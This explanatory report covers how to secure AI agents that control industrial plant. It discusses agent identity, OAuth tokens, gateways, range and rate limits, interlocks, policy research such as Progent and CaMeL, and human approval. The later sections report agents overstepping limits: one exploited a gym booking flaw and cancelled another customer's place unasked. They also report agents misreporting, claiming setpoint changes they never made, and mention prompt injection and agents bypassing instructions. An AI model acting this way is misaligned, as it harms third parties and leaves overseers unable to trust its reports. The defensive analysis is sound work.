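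The agent can then respond at any hour, and the operator can do other work. The dairy has to pay for engineers to set the limits, test them and keep a conventional control program ready to take over. Staff also need regular practice in running the heater by hand.

Limits stop extreme values but still allow poor ones, so the agent could leave the heater at 78 °C all week and waste steam. Two settings can also be within their limits but cause a problem together. If the agent may adjust both the heater and the pump, it could choose the lowest permitted temperature and the fastest permitted flow. The milk might then spend less than 15 seconds at the required heat. The dairy needs a limit on the combination, and the separate control that returns underheated milk has to measure flow as well as temperature.

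Direct writes also require a path from the agent into the plant. An intruder who takes over the agent can use that path too, although the PLC will limit the intruder's writes to the same range. If only the MCP server enforces the limits, an intruder who gets past it faces no limits.

Siemens promotes an architecture that connects WinCC OA to cloud models, including Claude and Gemini. The company advertises "controlled execution of operational commands" as one of its functions. An owner could make the connection read-only by leaving out the write tools, which would keep most of the benefit for a plant whose staff mainly want to ask questions about their data.

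### The case for letting agents control equipment

People who want AI to control equipment directly have good arguments. Automatic control is not new, and thermostats already work without anyone approving each adjustment. More advanced systems already run heavy industry. A session at a Rockwell Automation event describes how the cement producer Cimento Itambé used model predictive control on two kilns and three mills, then extended it to a third kiln and more mills. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the process to forecast the effects of possible settings and choose the best. Rockwell also sells Logix AI, which adjusts control outputs, according to OEM Magazine.

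Keeping a person in the loop also has drawbacks, as Google's operators found with their cooling system. Experienced staff are scarce, and a tired operator who approves 96 changes a shift is a weak safeguard. If a process changes slowly and has wide margins, a tested system with firm limits may well make fewer mistakes than that operator.

The best evidence for letting AI control industrial equipment comes from systems that work only with numbers, such as cement kiln controllers. Engineers can test these systems against years of past data. A language model that also reads emails and maintenance notes is open to prompt injection, so the success of those controllers is weak evidence that a general-purpose agent should have the same access.

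Better language models will weaken some of the agencies' objections, since models that hallucinate less give better advice and faster ones cause less delay. But even a model that never made a mistake of its own could receive a false reading or act for someone using a stolen credential. Those risks depend on the model's connection to the control network, so the owner has to limit them there.

Before deciding whether to let the agent adjust the heater directly, the dairy can run it in suggestion mode for several months and record which recommendations operators accept. Suppose they accept 980 out of 1,000. The dairy would then study the 20 they refused. If the PLC's limits would have blocked all 20, letting the agent make adjustments directly adds little risk. If operators refused some of them because they could smell burning or knew that a fitter was working on the pump, the agent lacks information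 it needs and should stay in suggestion mode.

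## Giving each agent its own identity and credentials

The dairy's PLC can reject a heater setting of 90 °C without identifying the sender. But if the dairy has two agents, one that may adjust the heater and one that may only read the steam meter, whatever receives their requests has to tell them apart, so each agent needs its own identity and credentials.

### Why agents shouldn't share accounts

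NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, calls credential sharing a bad idea in all contexts but says that people commonly share their own logins with agents. An example is giving the second agent the shift supervisor's login, which is the quickest way to connect it.

As with a borrowed browser session, the agent would have all her rights, and the log would record its actions under her name. The dairy also couldn't narrow the agent's access without narrowing hers. If the agent misbehaved, locking the account would lock her out too, just when she needed to fix the problem. The same problems arise when two agents share an account.

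NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system that operates it.

An agent that runs under an engineer's user account on her laptop shares that account, even if nobody gave it the password. NIST suggests running such agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer with access to only a few files and commands.

Separate identities are harder to arrange in homes. According to NIST, a company may struggle to distinguish a customer from an agent that uses the customer's password, and work on giving agents their own login devices is at an early stage. If a product allows extra users, the owner can at least create an account for the agent, such as a non-administrator account in Home Assistant.

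### Issuing access, step by step

Suppose the dairy wants to let an agent adjust the heater at night. It first registers the agent. ASD's ACSC recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The computer that runs the agent can generate two linked keys, keep the private one and register the public one. To prove the agent's identity, its software signs a fresh challenge with the private key, and the dairy's system checks the signature with the public key. The private key never crosses the network. The agencies also want systems to refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry, so an agent installed without permission can't connect.

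Larger organisations can automate this step. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists SPIFFE, a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running software. ASD's ACSC goes further and wants agents to prove they are running the expected, unmodified code. That check would expose a swapped program, but not a hostile instruction the agent had read in a delivery note, because reading the note doesn't change the code.

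Next, the dairy assigns the agent an owner and a role. The production manager owns it, and its role lets it read two temperatures and the steam meter and write one setpoint. If she leaves, someone else has to take over the agent, or it should lose its access. Booth and colleagues include a standard called SCIM that can create, update and withdraw identities across several systems, so staff don't have to update each system by hand.

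The concept paper asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for one task. The dairy could combine the two by giving the agent one fixed identity and numbering each run. The manager then has one entry to maintain, and the log still separates Tuesday's run from Wednesday's. If the agent starts helper agents, each should get its own number and no more rights than the agent that started it.

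The agent can now request a token, a digitally signed pass, from an authorization server. The dairy's token might contain the following:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Issued by | The dairy's authorization server |
| Agent | Heater agent, run 212 |
| Acting for | Production manager |
| Accepted by | The plant's MCP server only |
| Scope | Read temperatures and steam use, change the heater setpoint |
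| Expires | 02:15, 15 minutes after issue |

Scopes are usually fixed names, so a scope called "change the heater setpoint" doesn't limit the agent to 74–78 °C. NIST mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that allows more detailed permissions, which could include that range. The PLC should still enforce its own limit in case somebody issues a token with the wrong range.

At every call, the MCP server checks that the token's signature is genuine, that the token is meant for this server and hasn't expired, and that its scope covers the tool. ASD's ACSC also recommends checking each request against a central service that holds the rules. The dairy could then change a rule once and have it apply everywhere, but if the service failed, every agent would stop. That is tolerable only if the plant's conventional controls keep running without the agents.

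Finally, the token expires. ASD's ACSC advises using credentials that expire when the job ends. If the night's work runs until 3 a.m., the agent has to request a new token every 15 minutes, and the authorization server can refuse the request if the manager has changed the agent's role.

### Delegated access through OAuth

The heater agent runs on a schedule with nobody present. The warehouse manager's agent acts on her requests, so it needs part of her access to the loading door. OAuth is a standard for granting a program part of a person's access without giving it their password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies a draft of OAuth 2.1, the latest version, to MCP servers.

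When the manager's AI application first calls the building's server without a token, the server rejects the call and returns the address of the authorization server. The response should also name the required scope. The application opens the authorization server's page in the manager's browser, where she logs in and approves "read door status". The authorization server returns a one-time code, which the application exchanges for a token. The exchange also requires a secret that the application created at the start, so someone who intercepts only the code can't use it. The application then sends the token with every request.

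The application must state which MCP server it wants the token for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other. If the manager's agent also uses a weather server, this prevents a dishonest operator of that server from using its token to open the door. An MCP server also must not forward the tokens it receives to other systems. The building's server therefore needs its own credential for the door system and must check the manager's rights before using it. Otherwise it becomes a confused deputy, a program that uses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks that access.

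Suppose the manager now asks the agent to close the door. Her token covers only reading, so the server rejects the request and returns the missing scope. The specification recommends that the application then request a new token with both the old scopes and the new one. This saves her from approving the same things repeatedly, but it lets permissions build up during a session. She wanted the door closed only once, but the agent can keep closing it until the token expires, so short lifetimes matter most for tokens that allow writes.

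An agent acting on its own behalf may request the extra scope it needs or abandon the task. If the task involves equipment, abandoning it and leaving a message for the owner is safer.

The server's developer can also cause an agent to request more access than it needs. If the server rejects the first call without specifying a scope, the application requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to cover only basic functions, so it shouldn't include "unlock outside door".

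The July 2026 revision tightened the rules for agents that deal with several authorization servers. Agentic AI Foundation explains that a client must explicitly identify and validate its relationship with each server. Otherwise, a malicious server might obtain an authorization code meant for another. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires the client to check the authorization server's name, when the reply includes one, before exchanging the code. The client must also never reuse its credentials with a different authorization server.

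All of this is optional, and an MCP server can run without any authorization, as Agent DVR's local connection does by default. Under the specification, programs that communicate with a server on the same computer should not use this authorization process. Those servers instead take their credentials from the computer's settings, which often means a long-lived key. An owner therefore can't tell from "Supports MCP" on a product page whether the product checks who is calling.

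### How long a stolen credential keeps working

If the dairy replaces an agent's key once a year and somebody steals it at a random moment, the thief can use it for an average of 365 ÷ 2 = 182.5 days. A 15-minute token stolen at a random moment works for an average of 15 ÷ 2 = 7.5 minutes, so the stolen key works about 35,000 times as long.

How long a credential lasts matters because, as NIST notes, people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. A yearly key found in last week's log probably still works, whereas a 15-minute token will have expired. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), the guidelines cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens.

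In seven and a half minutes, a thief with a stolen token could still send 450 commands at one per second, and unlocking a door takes only one. Most tokens are "bearer" tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. NIST recommends a method called DPoP, which also requires proof that the sender holds a particular private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

The agent may also hold a credential that lasts longer than its access token. OAuth allows refresh tokens, which an application can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. A thief who takes a refresh token that lasts 30 days can use it for 15 days on average, even though each access token still expires after 15 minutes. The private key that a scheduled agent uses to request tokens needs the same protection as a refresh token, preferably in a hardware chip that never releases it.

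A short token lifetime doesn't help against prompt injection, because the agent carries out the hostile instruction with its own valid token. Expiry also doesn't undo the agent's actions, so a setpoint it changed at 02:14 stays in force after the token expires at 02:15.

NIST warns that an agent looking for a way to finish its task may find forgotten credentials on its computer and use them to gain more access than its own credentials allow. Before starting an agent, staff should search its computer for saved passwords and keys, then remove and replace any they find.

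Short-lived tokens also make agents depend on frequent renewals. With 15-minute tokens, an agent that works around the clock needs 96 a day, and if the authorization server goes down, every agent loses access within 15 minutes. A plant with an unreliable internet connection should keep that server on site. It should also keep its clocks accurate, because an MCP server whose clock is ten minutes slow will accept tokens for ten minutes after they expire.

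### Old devices that know only one password

A 15-year-old PLC can't check a token. It may have a single password that every engineer knows, or none. Giving the password to the agent would put it in the agent's settings, its logs and possibly the conversation sent to the model's provider.

The dairy can put a gateway in front of the PLC instead. The agent sends its request and token to the gateway, which checks both. The gateway then fetches the PLC's password from a vault, logs in, sends the one permitted command and returns the result. The agent never receives the password. Every login to the PLC still uses the same account, but the gateway's log records which agent made each request.

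CISA recommends vaults partly because they make it easier to change shared passwords regularly. The dairy should change the PLC's password as soon as the gateway is working, because anyone who knows the old one could otherwise bypass the gateway. The network also has to block other routes to the PLC, and this is the PLC's only protection if it has no password.

A jump host can also hold the password, but it usually opens a whole session on the operator's screen or the engineering software. That suits an engineer investigating a fault, but an agent could use everything on the screen, so a gateway that passes single commands is better for agents. If an agent needs a session, CISA suggests recording it and limiting it to set times, much as plants already limit outside contractors to maintenance windows.

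CISA advises against connecting the plant's login system directly to the office's. If the dairy used one system for both, an intruder who took over an office administrator's account could create an agent with rights to the heater. The plant's authorization server should therefore have its own administrators.

CISA points out that an expired certificate may stop a plant's operations if a device encrypts its messages. If the device only signs them, the messages remain readable, so operations can continue while staff replace the certificate. For many controllers, proving who sent a command matters more than keeping the command secret.

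A gateway concentrates risk because it can access the password of every device behind it. It needs its own strict access list, and no agent should run on the same computer. Operators also need a way in when the gateway fails. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and recommends short-lived, closely audited emergency accounts. The dairy could keep the credentials for one in a sealed envelope at the heater's local panel, and it shouldn't register that account for any agent.

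### Default passwords in Pennsylvania and Poland

In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards broke into controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics. One was at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, which took the system offline and switched to manual operation. Officials knew of no risk to the drinking water. According to a joint advisory by American and Israeli agencies, the hacked controllers were exposed to the internet and had default passwords or none. The agencies later counted at least 75 compromised devices, including at least 34 in American water and wastewater systems.

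On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a manufacturer and a power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national incident response team, reported in January 2026 that the farms' remote-access equipment required only a password and that some of the industrial devices still had default logins. The attackers damaged equipment at the farms, which lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity.

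Neither attack relied on an AI agent, and issuing tokens to agents would not have prevented either. An intruder who can reach a controller and knows its default password doesn't need a token. Owners should change default passwords and block direct internet access to controllers before working on agent identities.

Default passwords also cause problems when staff connect an agent to a device. The connection works at the first attempt, so nothing prompts the installer to change the password. The device's log then shows the same login for the agent and for a stranger who read the password in the manual. A gateway solves this logging problem only after somebody has changed the password.

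### The joint guidance on agentic AI

The six-agency guidance led by ASD's ACSC, which NSA (2026) announced on 30 April, sorts the dangers of agents into five groups. The examples in the table apply these groups to the dairy.

| Risk group | What can go wrong | Example at the dairy |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or somebody steals its identity | The agent that writes reports can also change setpoints |
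| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, or agents are poorly separated | A contractor's scheduling tool gets plant access that nobody reviews |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, deceives people or follows hostile instructions | Told to save steam, the agent switches off the heater |
| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | One agent misreads a sensor and three others act on the result |
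| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Four systems each hold part of the record of one wrong setpoint |

The agencies illustrate the first group with a purchasing agent that has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses gains the agent's rights, and can then change contracts and approve payments. A separate identity alone wouldn't have stopped this, because the agent also needed a narrow scope.

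The registry covers part of the second group as well as the first, because it ties each identity to an approved role. The agencies also separate reading from acting, using an "Orchestrator", a "Reader" and an "Actuator", which helps contain faults and hostile instructions. At the dairy, the reader could look at maintenance notes and temperatures but change nothing. The actuator could change the heater's setpoint, but it would receive only a number from the orchestrator and never see the notes. A hostile instruction in a note could still lead to a poor number, but it could only make the actuator set the heater within its limits.

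The split requires each of the three agents to have its own identity and credentials. If they all used one account, the reading agent would have the actuating agent's rights, and no permissions would enforce the boundary between them.

When one agent passes authority to another, the agencies want the delegation to have an expiry time and each grant in the chain to be recorded. The production manager might authorise the orchestrator until 6 am, and the orchestrator might authorise the actuator for 15 minutes. The record should show both steps so that an investigator can trace a change in temperature back to the manager. Each grant should give no more authority than the one before it. Agents must not be able to change their own privileges.

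The advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is harder to reconcile with the rest of the document. The same agencies recommend temporary credentials for high-impact actions and human approval for high-stakes ones, which would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions. They also support increasing agents' access and independence in stages, with caution until standards and tests mature, so the advice is best read as a starting point. The dairy could therefore start using the reader now but should wait to use the actuator.

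### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has not yet produced a practical guide to agent identity. The February concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions. The paper was open for comment until 2 April, and its questions were basic ones, including how to define least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

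It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference session. NIST has since published two posts, the August blog post on bad habits and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. In mid-November, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), still listed the project as "Soliciting Comments". The centre has released a summary of the responses and now accepts feedback continuously.

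The planned guide may be of limited use to building and plant owners. The concept paper suggests three uses for agents: helping office staff, analysing security information, and developing software. None of them involves physical equipment. The first phase also leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it may not help a building owner handle an access request from a lift contractor's agent.

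## Enforcing limits outside the model and deciding when a person must approve

A valid token shows that a request comes from the dairy's heater agent and that the agent may change the setpoint, but not that the new setpoint is sensible. Something other than the model has to check that, and for some actions the check has to be done by a person.

### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a permission

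Many owners start by writing a limit into the agent's instructions, such as "never set the heater above 78 °C". The model reads it along with the user's request, earlier tool results and any hostile text they contain, then produces its next action. That action usually respects the limit, but nothing stops the call if it doesn't. ASD's ACSC warns that agents may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. A permission is a rule in a separate program or device that blocks a forbidden call regardless of what the model produces.

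Instructions also tend to be incomplete, because the writer has to anticipate every harmful action. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside websites. In one case, the instructions forbade several kinds of action but not the kind the model took, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

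An Australian case reported in August 2026 shows what can happen when an agent is limited only by what a server enforces. Sharma (2026) reports in *AI agent hacks gym booking system* that a man called Andrew asked OpenClaw, an agent program running Claude, to book him a gym class. The agent found a flaw that let it reserve classes much further ahead than the gym allowed.

Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a popular class and asked whether the agent could move him up. According to a Chinese account, 紫牛新闻's *澳洲男子让AI代订健身课程，未料AI变“黑客”踢走排位靠前顾客* (2026), the agent discovered that the booking system did not check authorisation when someone cancelled another person's place. It tested this on the customer at the top of the list, and the cancellation worked. Andrew told it to undo the change, but the system did check authorisation when adding people, so the agent couldn't put back the customer,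 who would have to rejoin at the end of the queue.

Andrew hadn't asked the agent to remove anyone. A check on cancellations at the gym's server would have prevented the removal, just as the server's check on additions prevented the agent from repairing the damage. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the Australian authorities responded by advising people to review and approve agents' actions, particularly where other users or outside services are involved.

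Agents also choose more powerful tools than they need even when no flaw is involved. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a less privileged one would have been enough. Written instructions are still useful because an agent that has been told its limits wastes fewer calls, but the owner should assume that the agent will sometimes ignore its instructions.

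### Allowed tools and a check on each call

Suppose a small waterworks lets an agent adjust the dose of sodium hydroxide, an alkali that makes water less acidic and so less corrosive to pipes. The outermost layer of control is a list of allowed tools. The agent gets "read acidity", "read dose" and "set dose", and the server blocks all other tools. ASD's ACSC recommends listing approved versions as well as names, because an update can change what a tool does. If a later version of "set dose" also accepts a pump number, the agent may be able to dose a different tank.

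The next layer is a policy check, a program that examines each tool call and the values the agent has filled in. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited three popular agent toolkits: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent receives, but by default none authorises each call before running it. A developer who gives an agent a "set dose" tool has therefore permitted every dose unless another system limits it.

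A suitable rule for the waterworks is short:

`allow set_dose if pump = 2 and 50 <= ppm <= 150; refuse all other writes`

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege into five levels, only one of which is checking arguments. The examples in the table apply these levels to the waterworks.

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Which tools can the agent see? | "Set dose", but not "overwrite controller program" |
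| Invocation | Does this step need the tool? | No dose changes while the agent writes the monthly report |
| Arguments | Which device, and what value? | Pump 2 only, between 50 and 150 parts per million |
| Data | How much goes back to the model? | Acidity readings, but not the names of staff on shift |
| Delegation | What can a helper agent do? | A helper that studies trends cannot change the dose |

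Some checks use a trained classifier instead of written rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that looks for a model trying to escape its testing environment. If it detects an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier can catch behaviour that nobody wrote a rule for, but it can miss things. A range check always gives the same result for the same number, so the waterworks should have one even if it also uses a classifier.

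### Limits on value and rate of change at Oldsmar

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the cursor moving on his screen. The sodium hydroxide setpoint went from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. He changed it back immediately, and the water supply was never affected. Three days later, county sheriff Bob Gualtieri announced that an intruder had got in through remote-access software. Officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other safeguards would have caught the change.

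The incident may not have been an attack, though it became a standard example of one on a water system. In 2023 Al Braithwaite, who was Oldsmar's city manager when it happened, called it a "non-event" and attributed it to an employee's mistake. The FBI said its investigation could not confirm a targeted intrusion, and nobody has published evidence that settles the matter.

The same limits apply under either account, because an accidental entry and an attack would have sent the same number to the controller. A controller that accepted only doses from 50 to 150 ppm and changes of at most 10 ppm an hour would have refused 11,100 ppm on both counts. The value is 74 times the upper limit, and the increase of 11,000 ppm is 1,100 times the hourly allowance. Even without the upper limit, reaching 11,100 ppm in permitted steps would have taken 1,100 hours, or about 46 days.

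As with the dairy's heater, these limits don't catch a wrong value inside the range. If the right dose is 100 ppm and an agent with a faulty acidity reading asks for 110, the controller accepts it. The agent can then ask for another 10 ppm every hour and reach 150 after five hours without being refused. A cumulative limit of 20 ppm from the dose an operator last set would stop it at 120.

A rate limit of 10 ppm per call does almost nothing, because an agent can make five calls in five seconds. The controller should compare the new dose with every dose of the past hour and count changes from all agents together. The limit also has to cover every way of changing the dose. If another tool sets the pump's speed directly, the agent can exceed 150 ppm without changing the setpoint.

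A rate limit also slows corrections. The agent would need five hours to bring the dose back from 150 to 100, so an operator needs to be able to make the change at once. Letting the agent lower the dose faster than it raises it has its own risk, because too little sodium hydroxide can leave the water corrosive enough to draw lead out of old pipes.

### Hard-wired interlocks

An interlock is a device that prevents an action unless some physical condition holds. A hard-wired interlock works through switches, relays or mechanical parts, so no command from an agent can change its setting. For example, a switch in the water pipe can cut power to a dosing pump when the water stops flowing. A separate acidity probe can do the same when its reading passes a fixed limit.

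The size of the equipment can also act as a limit. If the pump at full speed adds only 200 ppm to the normal flow of water, a setpoint of 11,100 ppm can't raise the dose above 200 ppm at that flow. But the same pump would add 400 ppm if the flow fell by half, and far more if it nearly stopped, so the waterworks would need the flow switch even with a small pump.

Interlocks are too crude to distinguish a dose of 110 from a dose of 100, and every unnecessary trip interrupts treatment. They can also fail without anyone noticing, so staff have to test them. Maintenance workers sometimes bypass an interlock to work on a pump and forget to restore the interlock afterward. An agent should have no tool for bypassing or resetting interlocks. If an interlock trips after an agent's command, someone should find out why before the agent resumes.

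### Research on programmable privileges

A fixed rule suits a dosing pump, which does the same job every day. But an office agent may both book travel and pay invoices, and no single narrow rule fits both tasks. Researchers have therefore tried to generate a separate policy for each task, then enforce it with ordinary software.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the first policy from the user's request. If the user asks the agent to send a colleague, Alice, a summary of some emails, the policy may permit reading 20 emails and sending a message to Alice, and block everything else. The language model proposes changes to the policy as the agent learns more, and a solver, a program that compares rules by logic, checks each proposal. A change takes effect automatically only if the new policy allows no call that the current one blocks. Any other change needs approval.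 If a hostile email tricks the language model into proposing an extra recipient, the solver still classifies the change as an expansion, so it doesn't take effect without approval.

The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data, and on a second test set, ASB. When every expansion was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user, the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task required.

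The 39.9% baseline comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Without any added defence, 6.8% of the attacks succeeded against the newer Claude Sonnet 4, and Progent reduced that to 0.5%. Better models thus reduce the problem, but the outside check still stopped most of the remaining attacks.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent is only as good as its policies, which are easy to get wrong, and that hostile text in a tool's result may cause an update to loosen the rules. Requiring a person to approve any update that loosens the rules addresses the second problem, provided that the person reads the request.

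CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two language models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. The other reads untrusted material but can't change those steps. A hostile note couldn't add a step but could still supply a bad value, as with the dairy's separate reader and actuator. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this at each tool call. At the waterworks, a policy could refuse any dose that came from a contractor's note.

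Separating the models can make an agent fail tasks that require it to change its plan after reading something. CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss as modest and says CaMeL is much more secure than simpler defences, such as filtering the list of tools or marking untrusted text.

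*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the permission scopes that online services already publish. Its software takes the agent's plan, finds the set of scopes that covers every call while opening the fewest functions, and asks the user to approve any new scopes. When the researchers gave language models the same task, the best commercial models found the minimal set only 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%, which is a good reason not to let an agent decide which permissions it needs.

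Researchers found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that had more access than their tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, could use 50 functions but needed only 32.

More than one scope can be "minimal" for the same task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether its answer is the only one. In a building, a task might need access to either every sensor in one room or one sensor in every room, and somebody would have to decide which reveals less.

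MiniScope would not have helped at Oldsmar. It sets permissions for groups of tools and explicitly excludes attacks that use a permitted tool with different arguments, so it would require the same permission for a dose of 100 as for a dose of 11,100. Progent's rules and CaMeL's policies can check arguments, so an engineer could write the 50–150 range into either, but their published tests used office-style tasks.

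### A test on a real air-handling plant

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) put agents in charge of a plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. They asked the agents to raise either the chamber's temperature or the moisture of the air leaving it. Every command went through a program they call an invariant safety layer, which stayed the same in all 14 runs.

The layer first checked whether the agent was allowed to change that setpoint and whether the value was in range. Next, it checked whether a person had recently made a change, so that the agent would not override an operator. It then applied limits on the size of each step, the change per hour, the total change and the time between changes. If a command passed, the layer wrote the value, read it back from the plant and recorded the result.

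The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen named a setpoint that the agent wasn't allowed to change in that run. Another nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one exceeded the limit on a single step. The agents still brought the air into the target range in 12 of the 14 runs.

Eleven of the 15 commands for a forbidden setpoint were for the chilled water. These commands were sensible, since the plant's notes advise adjusting the chilled water together with the supply air temperature, but the agents didn't have permission to make the change. Joo and Kim hadn't told the agents which setpoint was available or what its limits were, and this information would probably have reduced the number of refusals. In one run, the agent kept requesting changes after it had used up its total allowance, and the test ended after five refusals in a row. Stopping after repeated refusals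 is a useful rule for any plant, because they mean that the agent is stuck or that someone is probing the limits.

| System | Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, office-style tasks | 39.9% before, 1.0% after | Roughly unchanged |
| Progent | ASB, ten agent scenarios | 70.3% before, 3.9% after | Roughly unchanged |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | Fewer than with simpler defences | 77%, against 84% undefended |
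| MiniScope | Invented requests for ten office applications | Not measured | Not measured |
| Joo and Kim's safety layer | Real air-handling plant | No attacks attempted | 12 of 14 runs |

Researchers have tested some of these systems against attackers, but only on simulated office work, and the one system that ran a real plant faced no attacker. A fixed range check should work just as well against a hostile command as against a mistaken one, since it depends only on the number. It is less clear how well automatically written policies would suit a plant, where two changes that are each permitted can be dangerous together.

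### Who sets the threshold and what the approver sees

Human approval is most useful for commands that fall within the fixed limits but could still be wrong. ASD's ACSC says that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. An agent that made this decision could wrongly skip approval, either through its own reasoning or because it followed instructions in a hostile note. The agent can still ask for approval when the rules don't require it, and the agencies want it to stop and consult someone when it is uncertain.

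At the waterworks, the engineer responsible for dosing could use the ranking of actions by physical consequence to set three bands. The agent can choose any dose from 95 to 105 ppm without approval. It needs a person's approval for other doses between 50 and 150 ppm, and the controller automatically refuses anything outside that range. An operator who wants 160 ppm has to change the limit through the plant's ordinary procedure.

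ASD's ACSC also suggests having other agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and requiring a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. A second agent may catch a careless error. But if both agents use the same model and read the same faulty acidity sensor, they may well make the same mistake, so the second approval adds less protection than it seems to.

The approver needs enough information to disagree. Zhu and colleagues note that Claude shows users the function and its arguments before it calls a tool on a custom MCP server. For a dosing pump, that might amount to "set_dose, 2, 108", which doesn't say what the dose is now. A better request would contain the following:

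| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Action and device | Change the sodium hydroxide dose on pump 2 |
| Current value, from the controller | 100 ppm |
| Proposed value and limits | 108 ppm, within 50–150 and 10 an hour |
| Evidence, from the sensors | Probe A shows acidic water, probe B shows normal water |
| The agent's reason | "Acidity has risen since 01:00" |
| Outside text the agent has read | One contractor's note |
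| If the change is wrong | Treated water may become too alkaline, so check the storage tank before release |
| Approval covers | This call only, for five minutes |

In this example the two probes disagree, and an operator who saw only the agent's reason would miss the disagreement. The gateway should fill in everything except that reason, because an agent's account of the plant can be false. In at least four of Joo and Kim's runs, agents reported setpoint changes they hadn't made. One agent issued no commands for over three hours but reported five changes, and for four of them it gave values supposedly read back from the plant.

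Once the operator approves, the gateway should send exactly the call shown on the screen. If the agent changes 108 to 118, or if the five minutes run out, it has to ask again. If nobody answers, the request should fail and the ordinary control program should keep dosing at 100 ppm. Otherwise, the agent could act without approval whenever the operator is too busy to respond.

### Approval fatigue

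Suppose the agent sends the operator 200 approval requests during an eight-hour shift, or one every 2.4 minutes. If the operator spends a minute on each, approvals take more than 40% of the shift. If two of the requests are wrong, the operator has to notice them after approving a long run of good ones.

People often pay little attention to permission requests and warnings. In a 2012 study of Android phones, Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions screen when installing an app. Professionals get used to warnings too. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of computer drug-safety alerts. They were right to override some of those alerts, which were much like the false alarms from the dairy's agent.

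Zhu and colleagues describe the same tension in current AI products. Asking before every call leads to decision fatigue, while asking only once, when the user connects a service, lets the agent act freely afterwards. Like a phone, MiniScope lets the user allow a request once, allow it for the session, always allow it, or refuse. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. At those rates, the waterworks operator would face 36 to 120 questions per shift instead of 200. But the simulated users were simple rules and a language model, so the figures show how often the software would ask but don't measure how carefully a tired person would answer.

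Batching approvals can reduce the number of questions. The operator could approve a plan for the night, such as "keep the dose between 90 and 110 ppm until 6 am, changing it at most once an hour", instead of up to eight separate changes. A harmful item can go unnoticed in a long list, so a batch should cover one device and one kind of change, and the screen should put anything unusual at the top. The operator also needs a way to cancel the rest of the plan if conditions change.

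Giving an agent a narrower task also reduces the number of approval requests. An agent asked to hold the acidity steady at a treatment plant needs three tools, whereas one asked to "look after the treatment plant" may need almost any tool and must request approval for each new one. On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's policy updates would have needed approval, because the rest left the policy unchanged or made it narrower.

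Automatic refusal spares people from reviewing commands they could only reject, such as a dose of 11,100 ppm. The safety layer on Joo and Kim's plant refused two-fifths of the commands without consulting anyone, and the agents still mostly reached their targets. Shi and colleagues found that refusing every expansion of an agent's permissions was the most secure of Progent's fully automatic settings.

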